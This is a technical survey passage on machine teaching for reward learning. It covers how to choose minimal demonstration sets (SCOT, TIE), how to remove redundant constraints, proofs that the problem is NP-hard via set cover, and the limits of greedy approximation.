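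When the learner is a person watching a robot, it is harder to know which alternatives they have in mind. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) describe a delivery robot whose penalty for mud is three times its penalty for a step. The robot first takes two extra steps to avoid mud. Later it drives through mud when avoiding it would take four. Someone who learned from the first run that mud is bad may expect the robot to take the longer detour, and would then learn from the second run that there is a limit to how bad mud is.

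The standard formula would compare the second run with routes that change one action and then return to the robot's policy. One such route avoids the mud at first and then goes through it, which makes no sense under any reward that Lee and colleagues consider. They argue that the formula can overestimate what a run teaches, because people don't check every alternative action at every step, and can also underestimate it, because people compare the run with complete plans that the formula leaves out.

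Their method samples reward weights the person might believe, computes the optimal plan for each, and compares the robot's run with those plans. Each comparison gives a linear constraint, because the plan is fixed once the weights are sampled. In the grid, if the method sampled (−1, 1) for the bottom left start, the optimal plan would be to stay in the grey cell, with feature counts of (1.9, 8.1). The teacher's feature counts are (1.9, 0), so the comparison gives w₁ ≤ 0, the constraint that the formula missed.

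In a user study, people who saw demonstrations selected using this more realistic set of alternatives did better on difficult tests of what the robot would do, but worse on easy ones. Later work has kept this approach. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) combines it with tests during teaching and softens the constraints, so that a reward that violates one becomes less likely instead of impossible. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) also compares the robot's policy with one the learner might expect.

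### Demonstrations and other kinds of feedback

A teacher can also give feedback on behavior that someone else produced. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compare demonstrations with three other kinds:

- In a comparison, the teacher says which of two runs is better.
- In a correction, the teacher supplies a better run from the same starting state as the agent's run.
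- In an emergency stop, the teacher halts a run, which the learner takes to mean that staying in that state is better than continuing.

If the teacher makes no errors, each preference between two runs gives one inequality, w · (Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0, where ξ⁺ is the preferred run, ξ⁻ is the other, and Φ sums the discounted features along a run. A demonstration gives many inequalities because the teacher rejects several actions at every step.

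Larian and colleagues measured how much of the space of possible weights remained after random feedback in one small grid with two features. With five queries of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. Demonstrations also left the smallest region at every budget from 1 to 20 queries, with 100 random samples for each budget. A single demonstration left only a narrow wedge, and comparisons came close only from about 15 queries.

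With unlimited feedback, the order changes, and comparisons leave the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Demonstrations only show that the best run beats the others, but comparisons can also show which of two bad runs is better.

In the running grid, the teacher could use such a ranking to compare the shortcut from the top right with the detour plus some wasted moves against a wall. With the true weights (−1, −4), the shortcut is worth −5.41. The detour is worth −5.22 with two wasted moves and −5.70 with three, so the shortcut ranks between them. These two comparisons put the grey penalty between 3.79 and 4.32 times the white penalty, while any number of demonstrations can establish only that it is at least 2.539 times as large. The comparisons leave about 0.5% of directions possible, compared with 6% for demonstrations.

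But the extra precision doesn't change behavior in this grid, because every reward inside the 6% wedge leads to the teacher's policy. Giving more feedback to shrink the region is therefore not always worthwhile. It can help when the learner will use the reward in another environment. Larian and colleagues also propose an algorithm that chooses which environments to teach in.

Counting queries also leaves out the effort each one takes. Giving a demonstration means doing the task well, while giving a comparison only means judging two runs. If a comparison takes a tenth of the time, a teacher might prefer comparisons even where five demonstrations tell the learner more than five comparisons.

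The ranking of the other kinds of feedback varies too. An emergency stop gives information only about features that appear in the halted run, so stopping an agent that has stayed on white cells teaches it nothing about grey. But in grids with lava, Larian and colleagues found that emergency stops worked better than comparisons when queries were random. The stops tended to come just before the agent entered lava, the most important thing to learn about, whereas two random runs rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

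Larian and colleagues state that unlimited comparisons always leave a strictly smaller region than unlimited demonstrations. This holds only under two conditions, the first of which is that no two runs from the same start tie for optimal. They define comparisons only for strict preferences, so a tie gives the learner no constraint. But demonstrations of both tied runs shrink the wedge to a half-line, as with the indifferent teacher whose true weights are (−1, −2.539). Strict comparisons among any finite set of runs leave a wedge around that half-line, so the demonstrations leave the smaller region.

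The second condition, which they state as an assumption in their appendix, is that at least one comparison adds a constraint that the demonstrations don't already imply. With a single feature, for example, the learner only has to find out whether its weight is positive or negative. If one demonstration settles that, comparisons can't narrow the possibilities further.

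## How is a small teaching set built?

The obvious way to find the smallest teaching set is to try every set of demonstrations. For each one, the teacher would run the learner's algorithm, plan with the reward it returns and check the loss. The grid in the running example has five possible runs, so there are only 31 non-empty sets to try. But a 9×9 grid with one candidate demonstration per cell has 2⁸¹ sets, about 2.4 × 10²⁴, and the teacher would have to solve a separate inverse problem for each.

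Brown and Niekum avoid this search by comparing constraints instead of learned rewards. When the teacher tolerates no loss, it is enough that the demonstrations' half-space constraints leave exactly the behavioral equivalence class of the teacher's policy. The teacher can check this without running the learner at all. Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), works as follows:

1. Plan with the true weights w* to find the optimal policy π.
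2. Compute the feature counts of π for every state and first action.
3. List one constraint vector for each rejected action in each state, and scale it to length 1.
4. Delete zero vectors, duplicates and redundant constraints.
5. Follow π from each starting state to get candidate demonstrations.
6. Record which of the surviving constraints each candidate produces.
7. Pick candidates until they cover every surviving constraint.

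Only the first step is a full planning problem. The second evaluates a policy the teacher already has, which requires solving one system of linear equations. In a 9×9 grid with four actions, the third step produces at most 243 vectors, so the fourth requires solving at most 243 small linear programs.

### From the policy to a list of constraints

Let μ^π(s) be the feature counts from state s when the agent follows π from the first step. They satisfy a Bellman equation, which relates the counts in one state to those in the next:

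μ^π(s) = φ(s) + γE[μ^π(s′)],

where s′ is the state that follows s under π. A terminal state contributes only its own features. One more step of the same kind gives the counts for any first action b:

μ^π(s, b) = φ(s) + γE[μ^π(s′)], where s′ is now the state that follows b.

In the grid, the terminal cell has counts (1, 0). The bottom left cell has (1, 0) + 0.9 × (1, 0) = (1.9, 0), the bottom middle has (1, 0) + 0.9 × (1.9, 0) = (2.71, 0), and so on back along each path. These counts are also called successor features.

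If a is the teacher's action in state s, the constraint vector for a rejected action b is v = μ^π(s, a) − μ^π(s, b), and the constraint is w · v ≥ 0. The term φ(s) cancels, so v depends only on where the two actions lead. If v is zero, both actions lead to the same feature counts and the constraint rules out no w, so the teacher can delete it.

SCOT scales every vector to length 1, because only the direction of v matters. Copies of the same constraint then become identical, which reduces the grid's fifteen vectors to four. Twelve moves give (−1, 0), and the three moves that involve the grey cell give (0.930, −0.366), (0.707, −0.707) and (0.100, −0.995). Code should compare directions with a small tolerance, because rounding errors can make two copies differ slightly.

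### Deleting redundant constraints

To test whether a constraint is redundant, a linear program can look for weights that violate it while satisfying all the others:

minimize w · v subject to w · u ≥ 0 for every other vector u on the list, and w · v ≥ −1.

If the minimum is 0, no such weights exist and v can be removed, but if it is −1, v must be kept. Without the lower bound of −1, the program would have no minimum in the second case, since doubling any weights that violate the constraint doubles the violation. Fukuda (2004), in *Is there any efficient algorithm to remove redundant inequalities from a system*, uses the same technique for linear inequalities in general.

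The program keeps (−1, 0) because some weights, such as (1, −1), satisfy the grid's other three constraints but give white cells a positive reward. It finds no weights that violate only (0.707, −0.707) or only (0.100, −0.995), so it removes both, leaving w₀ ≤ 0 and 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁.

The code should delete each redundant vector before it tests the next. If a constraint is listed twice, each copy is redundant while the other remains, so a program that tested both before deleting either would lose the constraint. Avis and Jordan (2025), in *Parallel Redundancy Removal in lrslib with Application to Projections*, show that the same can happen with two inequalities that look different, if the system also contains an equation that makes them equivalent. This is a danger when several processors share the work.

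Each linear program in this pass includes every constraint not yet deleted, which is wasteful if most are redundant. Fukuda, Gärtner and Szedlák (2014), in *Combinatorial Redundancy Detection*, describe a method by Clarkson as the fastest in practice. It tests each constraint only against those already found to be necessary. If these don't imply the constraint, the linear program returns weights that satisfy them but violate the constraint, and the method uses these weights to find another necessary constraint. Avis and Jordan timed both methods on a system of 40,000 inequalities, 91% redundant. Clarkson's method took 729 seconds and the standard pass took 8,515 seconds.

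Without the deletion step, SCOT still produces a valid teaching set, but a much larger one, because it also covers constraints that the learner could already infer. In Brown and Niekum's random 9×9 grids, SCOT chose about 17 state-action pairs on average with this step and about 67 without it.

### Facets and extreme rays

A teaching set must rule out all the wrong weights, but there are infinitely many, so the teacher cannot rule them out one by one. Instead, the teacher can cover the finite list of constraints that remain after deletion. There are two ways to picture these constraints.

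In the space of weights, the behavioral equivalence class is a cone with flat sides, or facets, and each surviving constraint forms one facet. The grid's wedge has two facets, along the lines w₀ = 0 and w₁ = 2.539w₀.

The other is to draw the constraint vectors themselves as arrows from the origin and add them together in all possible ways, with coefficients of zero or more. The results fill a second cone. A redundant vector is one that the others can produce, as in

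(0.1, −1) = (2.539, −1) + 2.439 × (−1, 0).

If w has a non-negative dot product with both vectors on the right, it also has one with the vector on the left. The extreme rays are the directions that no combination of the others can produce. Each extreme ray is perpendicular to one facet of the first cone, so counting rays or facets gives the same number of constraints to teach.

*Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* uses the second picture. Its learner scores each action as w · φ(s, a) and takes the one with the highest score, without inferring a reward. The geometry is the same as for a reward learner, but the constraint vectors are differences between the features of two actions instead of differences between feature counts.

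An example modeled on one in that paper, but with invented numbers, has three states and two features. The teacher rejects two actions in each state.

| State | Vector for the first rejected action | Vector for the second | Extreme rays covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | (2, −1) | (−1, 3) | both |
| t | (4, −2) | (1, 1) | (2, −1) only |
| u | (−2, 6) | (1, 2) | (−1, 3) only |

The true weights (1, 1) have a positive dot product with all six vectors. Two of the vectors are redundant because they are multiples of others: (4, −2) is twice (2, −1), and (−2, 6) is twice (−1, 3). The vectors (1, 1) and (1, 2) are also redundant, because (1, 1) = 0.8 × (2, −1) + 0.6 × (−1, 3) and (1, 2) = (2, −1) + (−1, 3). That leaves (2, −1) and (−1, 3) as the extreme rays.

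State s covers both rays, so one demonstration there teaches the teacher's choice in all three states. Demonstrating t and u also works but takes two demonstrations. Demonstrating only t is not enough. The weights (1, −0.5) satisfy both of t's constraints, but their dot product with (−1, 3) is −2.5, so a learner with these weights would take a rejected action in both s and u.

State t covers the first ray even if the program kept (2, −1) and deleted (4, −2) as its duplicate. The code therefore has to record coverage by matching directions, regardless of which state supplied the vector the program kept.

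### Why the teacher has to cover every extreme ray

Covering every extreme ray is necessary and sufficient to teach a version-space learner that requires the teacher's action to be strictly better than each alternative. The proof assumes that some weights w* make the teacher's action the single best one in every state.

Suppose first that the demonstrations cover every extreme ray. Any constraint vector v, from any state, is then a combination of demonstrated vectors, v = λ₁u₁ + … + λₖuₖ, with no negative coefficients. The learner's weights satisfy w · uᵢ > 0 for every demonstrated vector, so

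w · v = λ₁(w · u₁) + … + λₖ(w · uₖ) > 0.

The learner therefore prefers the teacher's action to every alternative, including in states that it has never seen.

Now suppose that the demonstrations miss an extreme ray, and let r be a constraint vector on it. No combination of the demonstrated vectors can produce r, so r lies outside the cone they span. A plane through the origin then separates r from that cone, which means there are weights w with w · u ≥ 0 for every demonstrated vector u, but w · r < 0. Adding a small enough multiple of w* to w makes all the products with demonstrated vectors strictly positive and keeps the product with r negative. The resulting weights fit all the demonstrations but favor an action that the teacher rejected. Since a version-space learner may end up with any weights that fit, the demonstrations have failed to teach it.

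The same argument works for a learner that accepts ties, with ≥ in place of >, if the goal is to narrow the possible reward functions to exactly the behavioral equivalence class. Under these assumptions, the smallest collection of demonstrations that covers the extreme rays is therefore also the smallest teaching set.

*Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* turns the proof into an algorithm called TIE (Teach using Iterative Elimination). It goes through the vectors one at a time, and for each vector x it solves

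minimize w · x subject to w · x′ ≥ 1 for every other vector x′.

If x is a combination of the others, w · x is at least the sum of the coefficients, so the minimum is positive and TIE deletes x. Otherwise, some weights make w · x negative, and scaling them up makes it arbitrarily negative, so TIE keeps x. A solver will report this second case as "unbounded", which here means that x should be kept, not that there was an error. Once one vector remains for each extreme ray, TIE looks for the fewest states that cover them all.

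The paper's main example is a game on a board with six slots. Each slot is empty or holds one of four kinds of diamond, and the player has to pick the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost if several tie. There are 5⁶ − 1 = 15,624 non-empty boards, and each gives five comparisons between the correct slot and another. The learner sees two features of each slot, its position and the number of edges on its diamond.

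The 78,120 comparisons together have only two extreme rays. The first, (1, 0), comes from boards where the best diamonds tie, and the learner learns from it to prefer slots further right. The second, (−5, 1), comes from boards where the best diamond is in slot 1 and a diamond with one edge fewer is in slot 6. The learner learns from it that one extra edge matters more than five places to the right. No single board gives both rays, because the correct slot must be to the right of another slot for the first and must be slot 1 for the second. The teaching dimension is therefore two.

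### Choosing the demonstrations

Let U be the set of surviving constraints and C(τ) the ones that a candidate demonstration τ produces. The remaining problem is

minimize |D| subject to the union of C(τ) over all τ in D being equal to U.

Choosing the fewest candidates that together cover every constraint is the set cover problem, which is hard in general. SCOT therefore uses a greedy rule, adding at each step the candidate that covers the most uncovered constraints. TIE can also use this rule, but it gives the exact teaching dimension only if it solves the cover problem exactly. For a small problem, a teacher can do this with an integer program that has one yes-or-no variable per candidate and requires at least one chosen candidate to cover each constraint.

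In the grid, the run from the top right covers both surviving constraints, so SCOT picks it and stops. If the candidates are single state-action pairs, SCOT stops after "down" in the top right cell. A learner that accepts ties needs one more pair, which SCOT leaves out because it counts coverage with the half-space formula.

Brown and Niekum generate m runs from each starting state and say that one run is enough if the policy is deterministic. This is true only if the environment is also deterministic, because otherwise the same policy can visit different states on different runs.

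The proof that SCOT always stops also assumes that the teacher can demonstrate every optimal state-action pair. If episodes in the grid began only in the bottom row, no run would visit the top right cell, so the constraint from that cell would stay uncovered and the loop in SCOT's pseudocode would never end. A simple fix is to build U only from states that the candidate runs visit.

Larian and colleagues extend SCOT to several environments by solving two cover problems. Their algorithm first picks environments that together can produce every constraint direction, then picks feedback within them.

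### Where the procedure falls short

SCOT solves the teaching problem only for ε = 0, so a teacher who would accept a loss of 0.3 gets the same teaching set as one who accepts none. In the grid, both teachers need one run anyway. In a larger environment, though, one facet might matter only in a state that the agent rarely visits, and a tolerant teacher could leave out the demonstration that covers it. To find out which facets are safe to leave out, the teacher has to compute the loss for the weights that the learner might then choose, which requires much of the planning that SCOT avoids.

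The procedure also needs the transition probabilities to compute feature counts. Brown and Niekum point out that other methods can estimate the counts from experience, but the deletion step is sensitive to errors in them. If the twelve copies of (−1, 0) each had a slightly different error, they would become twelve directions, and only the outermost would be an extreme ray. If that one came from the grey cell, which the run from the top right never visits, SCOT would add a second run just to cover a direction created by estimation error, unless the code's tolerance was wide enough to merge the copies.

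A continuous environment has infinitely many states, so nobody can list every constraint. Brown and Niekum suggest sampling optimal runs and using the same sample both to build U and to supply the candidate demonstrations. The algorithm then always finishes, but it can't detect whether the sample missed a constraint. If a sample of the grid's cells left out the top right, the surviving constraints would be w₁ ≤ w₀ ≤ 0. SCOT would cover them and stop, and the learner might still take the shortcut. Larian and colleagues still list continuous environments and noisy feedback as future work.

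Ties make the list of surviving constraints ambiguous. If the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state, the learner gets an equation, w · v = 0, and the class has no interior. Adding any multiple of v to another constraint then leaves the class unchanged. As Avis, Fukuda and Picozzi note in *On Canonical Representations of Convex Polyhedra*, such a class has infinitely many descriptions with no redundant constraints. Fukuda and colleagues add that deleting one redundant constraint can make another one necessary, so which constraints survive depends on the order in which they are tested.

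For example, let the true weights be (1, 1), and take two states, p and q. The teacher has two equally good actions in p and rejects a third. Demonstrating both good actions gives the vectors (1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The teacher rejects a single action in q, which gives (2, −1). The two demonstrations in p are a complete teaching set, because the vector from q is the sum of two vectors from p, (2, −1) = (1, 0) + (1, −1).

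But suppose the program tests (1, 0) and (0, 1) first. Both are redundant as long as (2, −1) is on the list, so the program deletes them and must then keep (2, −1). Only the demonstration in q covers this vector, so SCOT returns three pairs when two would be enough. The three pairs still teach the right rewards, but even an exact solver would now give the wrong teaching dimension.

Avis and Jordan's procedure prevents this mistake. It starts with a linear program that, for constraints of this kind, amounts to maximizing t subject to t ≤ 1 and w · v ≥ t for every non-zero vector v. If the maximum is 1, the class has an interior. A maximum of 0 means some inequality always holds as an equation, so the procedure finds those equations and uses them to eliminate variables before it looks for redundancy. With w₁ = w₂, the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1) all reduce to the constraint w₁ ≥ 0, which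 the pairs from p already cover.

With several ties, the teacher also has to choose which equations to demonstrate. If w · v₁ = 0 and w · v₂ = 0, then w · (v₁ + v₂) = 0, and any two of the three equations imply the third. Set cover requires a fixed list of elements, so it can't express the requirement to demonstrate any two of these three equations.

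## How hard is it to find the exact minimum?

SCOT chooses demonstrations greedily because set cover is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

That alone doesn't make teaching hard. Brown and Niekum translate teaching problems into set cover problems, so any method for set cover also solves teaching. But easy problems can be translated this way too. For example, counting the distinct numbers on a list is a set cover problem in which every subset contains a single number, and you can solve it without a set cover algorithm.

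A proof of hardness has to turn an arbitrary set cover problem into a teaching problem, not the reverse, so that the smallest teaching set gives the smallest cover. A fast algorithm for finding the smallest teaching set would then solve set cover quickly too.

### Turning subsets into states

*Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* gives such a proof for a learner that copies a linear policy. Each subset becomes a state and each element becomes an extreme ray. The teacher takes the same action in every state, and each state's rejected actions supply the constraint vectors for the elements in its subset. If a subset has fewer elements than there are rejected actions, the spare actions repeat one of the vectors.

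The proof needs a separate extreme ray for each element, since otherwise the teacher could skip some elements. It places the vectors on a circle, with element k at the angle 2πk/n, where n is the number of subsets. These angles repeat when there are more elements than subsets. For example, take five elements and the four subsets {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {5}. The smallest cover has three subsets, but elements 1 and 5 are both at 90 degrees, so demonstrating the states for {1, 2} and {3, 4} would be enough.

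Distinct points on any convex curve fix this. One choice is

v_k = (k, k², 1),

which also has whole-number coordinates, so a computer can store it exactly. To see that each v_k is an extreme ray, consider the weights w = (−2k, 1, k² − ½). Their product with the vector for element j is

w · v_j = j² − 2kj + k² − ½ = (j − k)² − ½.

This is −½ for element k and at least ½ for every other element. So if the demonstrations leave out element k, these weights fit all of them, but give a rejected action a higher score than the teacher's in every state whose subset contains k. The true weights can be (0, 0, 1), whose product with every vector is 1, so the teacher's action is best in every state.

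Here is a small case with six elements and three subsets:

| State | Subset | Constraint vectors |
|---|---|---|
| p | {1, 2, 3} | (1, 1, 1), (2, 4, 1), (3, 9, 1) |
| q | {3, 4, 5} | (3, 9, 1), (4, 16, 1), (5, 25, 1) |
| r | {4, 5, 6} | (4, 16, 1), (5, 25, 1), (6, 36, 1) |

Demonstrating p and q leaves out element 6. The learner may then choose (−12, 1, 35.5), which satisfies all five constraints it has seen, but whose dot product with (6, 36, 1) is −0.5, so the learner takes a rejected action in r. Demonstrating p and r covers all six elements and teaches the policy. In general, a set of demonstrations teaches the policy exactly when its subsets cover every element. Because the translation from set cover takes polynomial time, finding the smallest teaching set is NP-hard.

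It is also no harder than set cover. *Algorithms and Hardness Results for the (k,ℓ)-Cover Problem* (2025) describes the yes-or-no version of set cover, deciding whether some t subsets cover everything, as NP-complete. This means it is NP-hard but a proposed answer is quick to check. The same is true of deciding whether t demonstrations are enough to teach, because linear programs can check whether the constraints from a proposed set imply all the others.

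### From policies to rewards

The theorem is about learners that copy a policy, and the paper treats reward learners as a different kind of learner. But the result carries over with a short argument. Suppose that every episode ends after one action and that the reward depends on both the state and the action, R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a). Nothing happens after the action, so

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a).

In one-step episodes, the constraint vector for a rejected action b is φ(s, a) − φ(s, b), as it is for the policy learner. The two learners face the same inequalities, so they need the same demonstrations, as long as they treat ties the same way. There is also no need to specify what a learner expects after a rejected action, because the episode ends there.

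In Brown and Niekum's setting the reward depends only on the state. The argument still works if each action leads to its own terminal state, and that terminal state has the features that belonged to the action. If action a leads from s to the terminal state t, then

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s) + γ w · φ(t).

The first term is the same for every action in s, so it cancels when the learner compares two actions. The factor γ shortens every constraint vector without changing its direction. In state r of the example, the teacher's action could lead to a terminal state with features (0, 0, 0), and the rejected actions to terminal states with features (−4, −16, −1), (−5, −25, −1) and (−6, −36, −1). Under the true weights (0, 0, 1), the discounted reward from the terminal state is then 0 for the teacher's action and −γ for each of the others.

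If episodes can begin in any of the original states, a learner that misses an extreme ray may lose value in at least one of them and so fail the teacher's test for ε = 0. Finding the minimum for an arbitrary tolerance ε is at least as hard, because it includes the case ε = 0. A one-step run is a single state-action pair, so the problem is hard whether the teacher counts runs or pairs.

### Where the difficulty begins

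Not every teaching problem is hard. When demonstrations are single state-action pairs, the difficulty depends on the number of features and the number of actions:

| Features | Actions | Finding the exact minimum |
|---|---|---|
| two | any number | check whether one state covers every extreme ray |
| any number | two | count the extreme rays |
| any number | three | solve a matching problem |
| three or more | four or more | NP-hard in general |

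The first three rows assume that the teacher's action is strictly the best one in every state, which avoids the complications that ties cause.

With two features, the constraint vectors lie in a plane, and a cone in a plane has at most two extreme rays. The teacher therefore never needs more than two demonstrations, and needs only one if some state covers both rays. The running grid and the diamond game, which has 15,624 boards, both have two features.

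With two actions, the teacher rejects only one action in each state, so a demonstration covers at most one extreme ray. The minimum number of demonstrations is therefore the number of extreme rays, regardless of how many features there are. Once linear programs have removed the redundant constraints, finding the minimum only requires counting the distinct rays that remain.

With three actions, a demonstration covers at most two rays. We can draw each ray as a dot, and each state that covers two rays as a line between them. The task is then to touch every dot with as few lines as possible, which is the minimum edge cover problem. A fast algorithm can find a maximum matching, the largest set of lines that share no dots. The teacher demonstrates the states in that matching, then adds one more state for each dot that is still untouched. If there are r rays and the matching has m lines, the total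 is m + (r − 2m) = r − m demonstrations.

For example, suppose there are five rays and four states, which cover {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 5}. A maximum matching has two lines, such as {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Ray 5 is left over, and covering it takes one more state, so the minimum is 5 − 2 = 3 states.

The method stops working when a demonstration can cover three rays. Fürer and Yu (2011) explain in *Packing-Based Approximation Algorithm for the k-Set Cover Problem* that matching solves set cover when no subset has more than two elements, but the problem is NP-hard once subsets can have three. Covering three rays requires three rejected actions plus the chosen one, so four actions in all, and the vectors (k, k², 1) require only three features.

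Brown and Niekum's random grids have four actions and eight features, which puts them in the last row of the table, but grids could still be an easier special case. The hardness proof uses terminal states whose features can be chosen freely, whereas in a grid each move leads to a neighboring cell, and the feature counts of neighboring cells are closely related.

### Whole runs are hard even with two actions

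Counting runs instead of pairs makes the two-action case hard again, because a run can reveal many constraints even if each state on it reveals only one. To show this, we can build a chain of states for each subset, with one state per element. In each state the agent can either continue along the chain or leave it. Continuing past the last state ends the episode, and every state on this path has features (0, 0, 0). Leaving at the state for element k leads to a terminal state with features (−k, −k², −1).

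Under the true weights (0, 0, 1), continuing carries no penalty and leaving carries one, so the teacher always continues. Each choice to continue gives the constraint vector for that state's element, scaled by a power of γ that doesn't change its direction. If episodes begin only at the start of a chain, a run covers exactly the elements of one subset. Finding the fewest runs is therefore set cover again, and it is NP-hard even with chains of three states.

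The learner can't avoid this by considering what it would do later in the run. If the demonstrations leave out element k, the weights (−2k, 1, k² − ½) fit all of them, because these weights make leaving worthwhile only in the states for element k, and no demonstrated chain contains such a state. But a learner with these weights would leave any chain that does contain one.

The exact minimum is easy to find when the teacher counts state-action pairs in the same environment. Each pair covers one element, so the minimum is the number of elements.

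The algorithm that Larian and colleagues propose starts by choosing environments, which is hard for the same reason. One environment can supply many constraints, so this step is a set cover problem even if the agent has only two actions in every state.

### When the hard part is getting there

Walsh and Goschin proved earlier that teaching in a Markov decision process is NP-hard, but their problem is hard for a different reason. They start from the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. They turn each city into a state with an unknown reward, and the road between two cities into a row of states whose rewards are known to be zero, so that a longer road takes more steps.

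Their learner sees the reward of each state the teacher visits, and teaching effort is the number of steps in one continuous walk from a fixed starting state. The learner has to see every city, so choosing what to show is trivial and the only difficulty is finding the shortest walk that visits them all.

The proof leaves out two details, but neither is a serious problem. First, the lesson ends at the last city, while a traveling salesman has to return home. The version without the return trip is also NP-hard. Second, a road of length one million would need about a million states, so the translation is fast only when distances are small. But the traveling salesman problem is still NP-hard when every distance is 1 or 2.

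For a reward learner the situation is reversed. It never sees a reward, so the teacher has to work out which choices are informative, but the steps between demonstrations aren't counted. Neither proof therefore implies the other. A teacher would face both difficulties if it had to drive a robot from the end of one demonstration to the start of the next and every step counted. Walsh and Goschin's practical method handles them one at a time, first picking a set of examples greedily and then repeatedly walking to the nearest example not yet shown.

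### Exact answers in practice

NP-hardness describes the worst case as problems grow, and many individual problems are easy. If the minimum is small, the teacher can find it by trying every small set. In the diamond game, a computer can easily check all of the roughly 122 million pairs of boards. If there are few extreme rays, the number of states hardly affects the difficulty, because a program can record the fewest demonstrations that cover each combination of rays, and 20 rays have only about a million combinations.

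A problem can also be easy when it has many rays. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* gives an example called the polygon tower, with three features and states numbered from 2 to n. The constraint vectors of state s point to the corners of a regular polygon with s sides, and two states cover the same ray when their corners line up. With n = 6 there are 12 extreme rays, and the smallest teaching set consists of states 4, 5 and 6. State 3 is unnecessary because the hexagon's corners include those of the triangle, and state 4 likewise covers the rays of state 2.

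In general, the teacher has to show every state that does not divide a larger one, which means every state above n/2. (The paper's proposition reverses the division, but its proof supports this version.) Each such state s covers the ray at 360/s degrees, which no other state covers. The minimum contains only these required states, so finding it takes no search. A problem can be hard only if it has rays that several states could cover, with no obvious reason to choose one state over another.

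For problems with real choices, the usual exact method is an integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each demonstration. Solvers repeatedly fix one variable, compute a bound on how good the remaining options could be, and drop branches that can't beat the best answer so far, so they don't try every combination. Set cover is a standard test problem for these solvers. *A General Neural Backbone for Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization via Dual Attention* (2026) uses problems with 400 elements and 750 sets, and larger ones with 500 elements and 1,000 sets.

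*On Solving the Set Covering Problem with Conflicts on Sets* (2025) reports times for a more complicated version of the problem, in which sets have different weights and some of them conflict. One integer program found a provably optimal answer to each of seven standard problems in between 82 seconds and 26 minutes. A different exact solver failed to finish six of the seven within an hour.

Teaching may be harder for these solvers than such results suggest, because every demonstration normally counts the same. Demirović, Le Calvar and colleagues report in *An Exact Algorithm for Unicost Set Covering* that general-purpose solvers can handle problems with varying costs efficiently, sometimes within seconds, but do much worse when all costs are equal. They gave the commercial solver CPLEX ten minutes for each of 45 equal-cost problems, and it didn't prove any of its answers optimal. Its answers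 were still good, averaging 32.7 sets compared with 31.8 for a specialized search method that can't prove optimality.

A teacher can sometimes prove that a set of demonstrations is a minimum in another way, by finding a collection of rays such that no single demonstration covers more than one of them. The teacher then needs at least as many demonstrations as there are rays in the collection. In the six-element example, no state covers both ray 1 and ray 6, so two demonstrations are necessary, and p and r are a minimum. Demirović and colleagues found the largest such collections within a second on their test problems. However, this bound can be lower than the minimum. If three states cover {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, every two rays share a state, so the bound is one, but the minimum is two.

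The teaching problems studied so far are often smaller than these tests. In Brown and Niekum's 9×9 grids, for instance, a deterministic policy gives the teacher at most 81 state-action pairs to choose from, and an integer program may well find the exact minimum at that size.

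## How close do greedy methods come to the minimum?

SCOT's greedy rule always adds the demonstration that covers the most uncovered constraints. This is fast, but it can use more demonstrations than necessary. Suppose there are six constraints, and the three available demonstrations cover {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {1, 2, 4, 5}. The first two together cover all six constraints, but the greedy rule starts with the third because it covers four. It then needs both of the others to cover 3 and 6, so it uses three demonstrations instead of two. These subsets arise in a teaching problem with three features and five actions, built from the vectors (k, k², 1) in the hardness proof.

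Two papers on teaching each give a limit on how far greedy selection can exceed the minimum, but neither limit is correct as written. Brown and Niekum call SCOT a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations, but that ratio applies to a different problem, in which the number of demonstrations is fixed in advance. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* gives a ratio of log(|A| − 1), which leaves out a term that matters when there are few actions.

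### With a fixed number of demonstrations

If the teacher can give only k demonstrations, greedy selection covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum number of constraints that k demonstrations can cover. *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (Feige, 1998) gives a short proof.

Let n be the number of constraints that the best k demonstrations cover, and call n minus the number covered so far the shortfall. Those k demonstrations could still make up the whole shortfall between them, so at least one of them would make up 1/k of it or more. The greedy pick covers at least as many new constraints as that one. Each pick therefore multiplies the shortfall by at most 1 − 1/k, and after k picks the greedy set covers at least

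1 − (1 − 1/k)^k

of what the best set covers. This is 100% for one demonstration, 75% for two and about 70% for three, and it falls toward 1 − 1/e as k grows. In the six-constraint example, the first two greedy picks cover five constraints out of six, or 83%.

### Covering every constraint

A teacher who tolerates no loss has to cover all the constraints, and the question is then how many demonstrations that takes. Let q be the most constraints that any one demonstration covers. Greedy selection uses at most H(q) times the minimum, where

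H(q) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/q,

which is roughly ln q + 0.58 for large q.

The proof gives each greedy pick a weight of 1 and splits it equally among the constraints the pick newly covers, so the weights of all the constraints add up to the number of picks. Suppose a demonstration in the smallest cover covers r constraints. When greedy selection reaches the first of them, all r are still uncovered, so this demonstration could have covered r new constraints. The greedy pick covered at least as many, so the first constraint's weight is at most 1/r. By the same argument, the next constraint's weight is at most 1/(r − 1), and so on up to 1 for the last. The total for this demonstration is at most H(r), which is at most H(q). If the smallest cover has m demonstrations, the weights of all the constraints add up to at most m × H(q), so greedy selection makes at most that many picks.

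In the example, constraints 1, 2, 4 and 5 each get a charge of 1/4, and constraints 3 and 6 each get a charge of 1. The bound is 2 × H(4), or about 4.2, so greedy selection could not have used more than four demonstrations.

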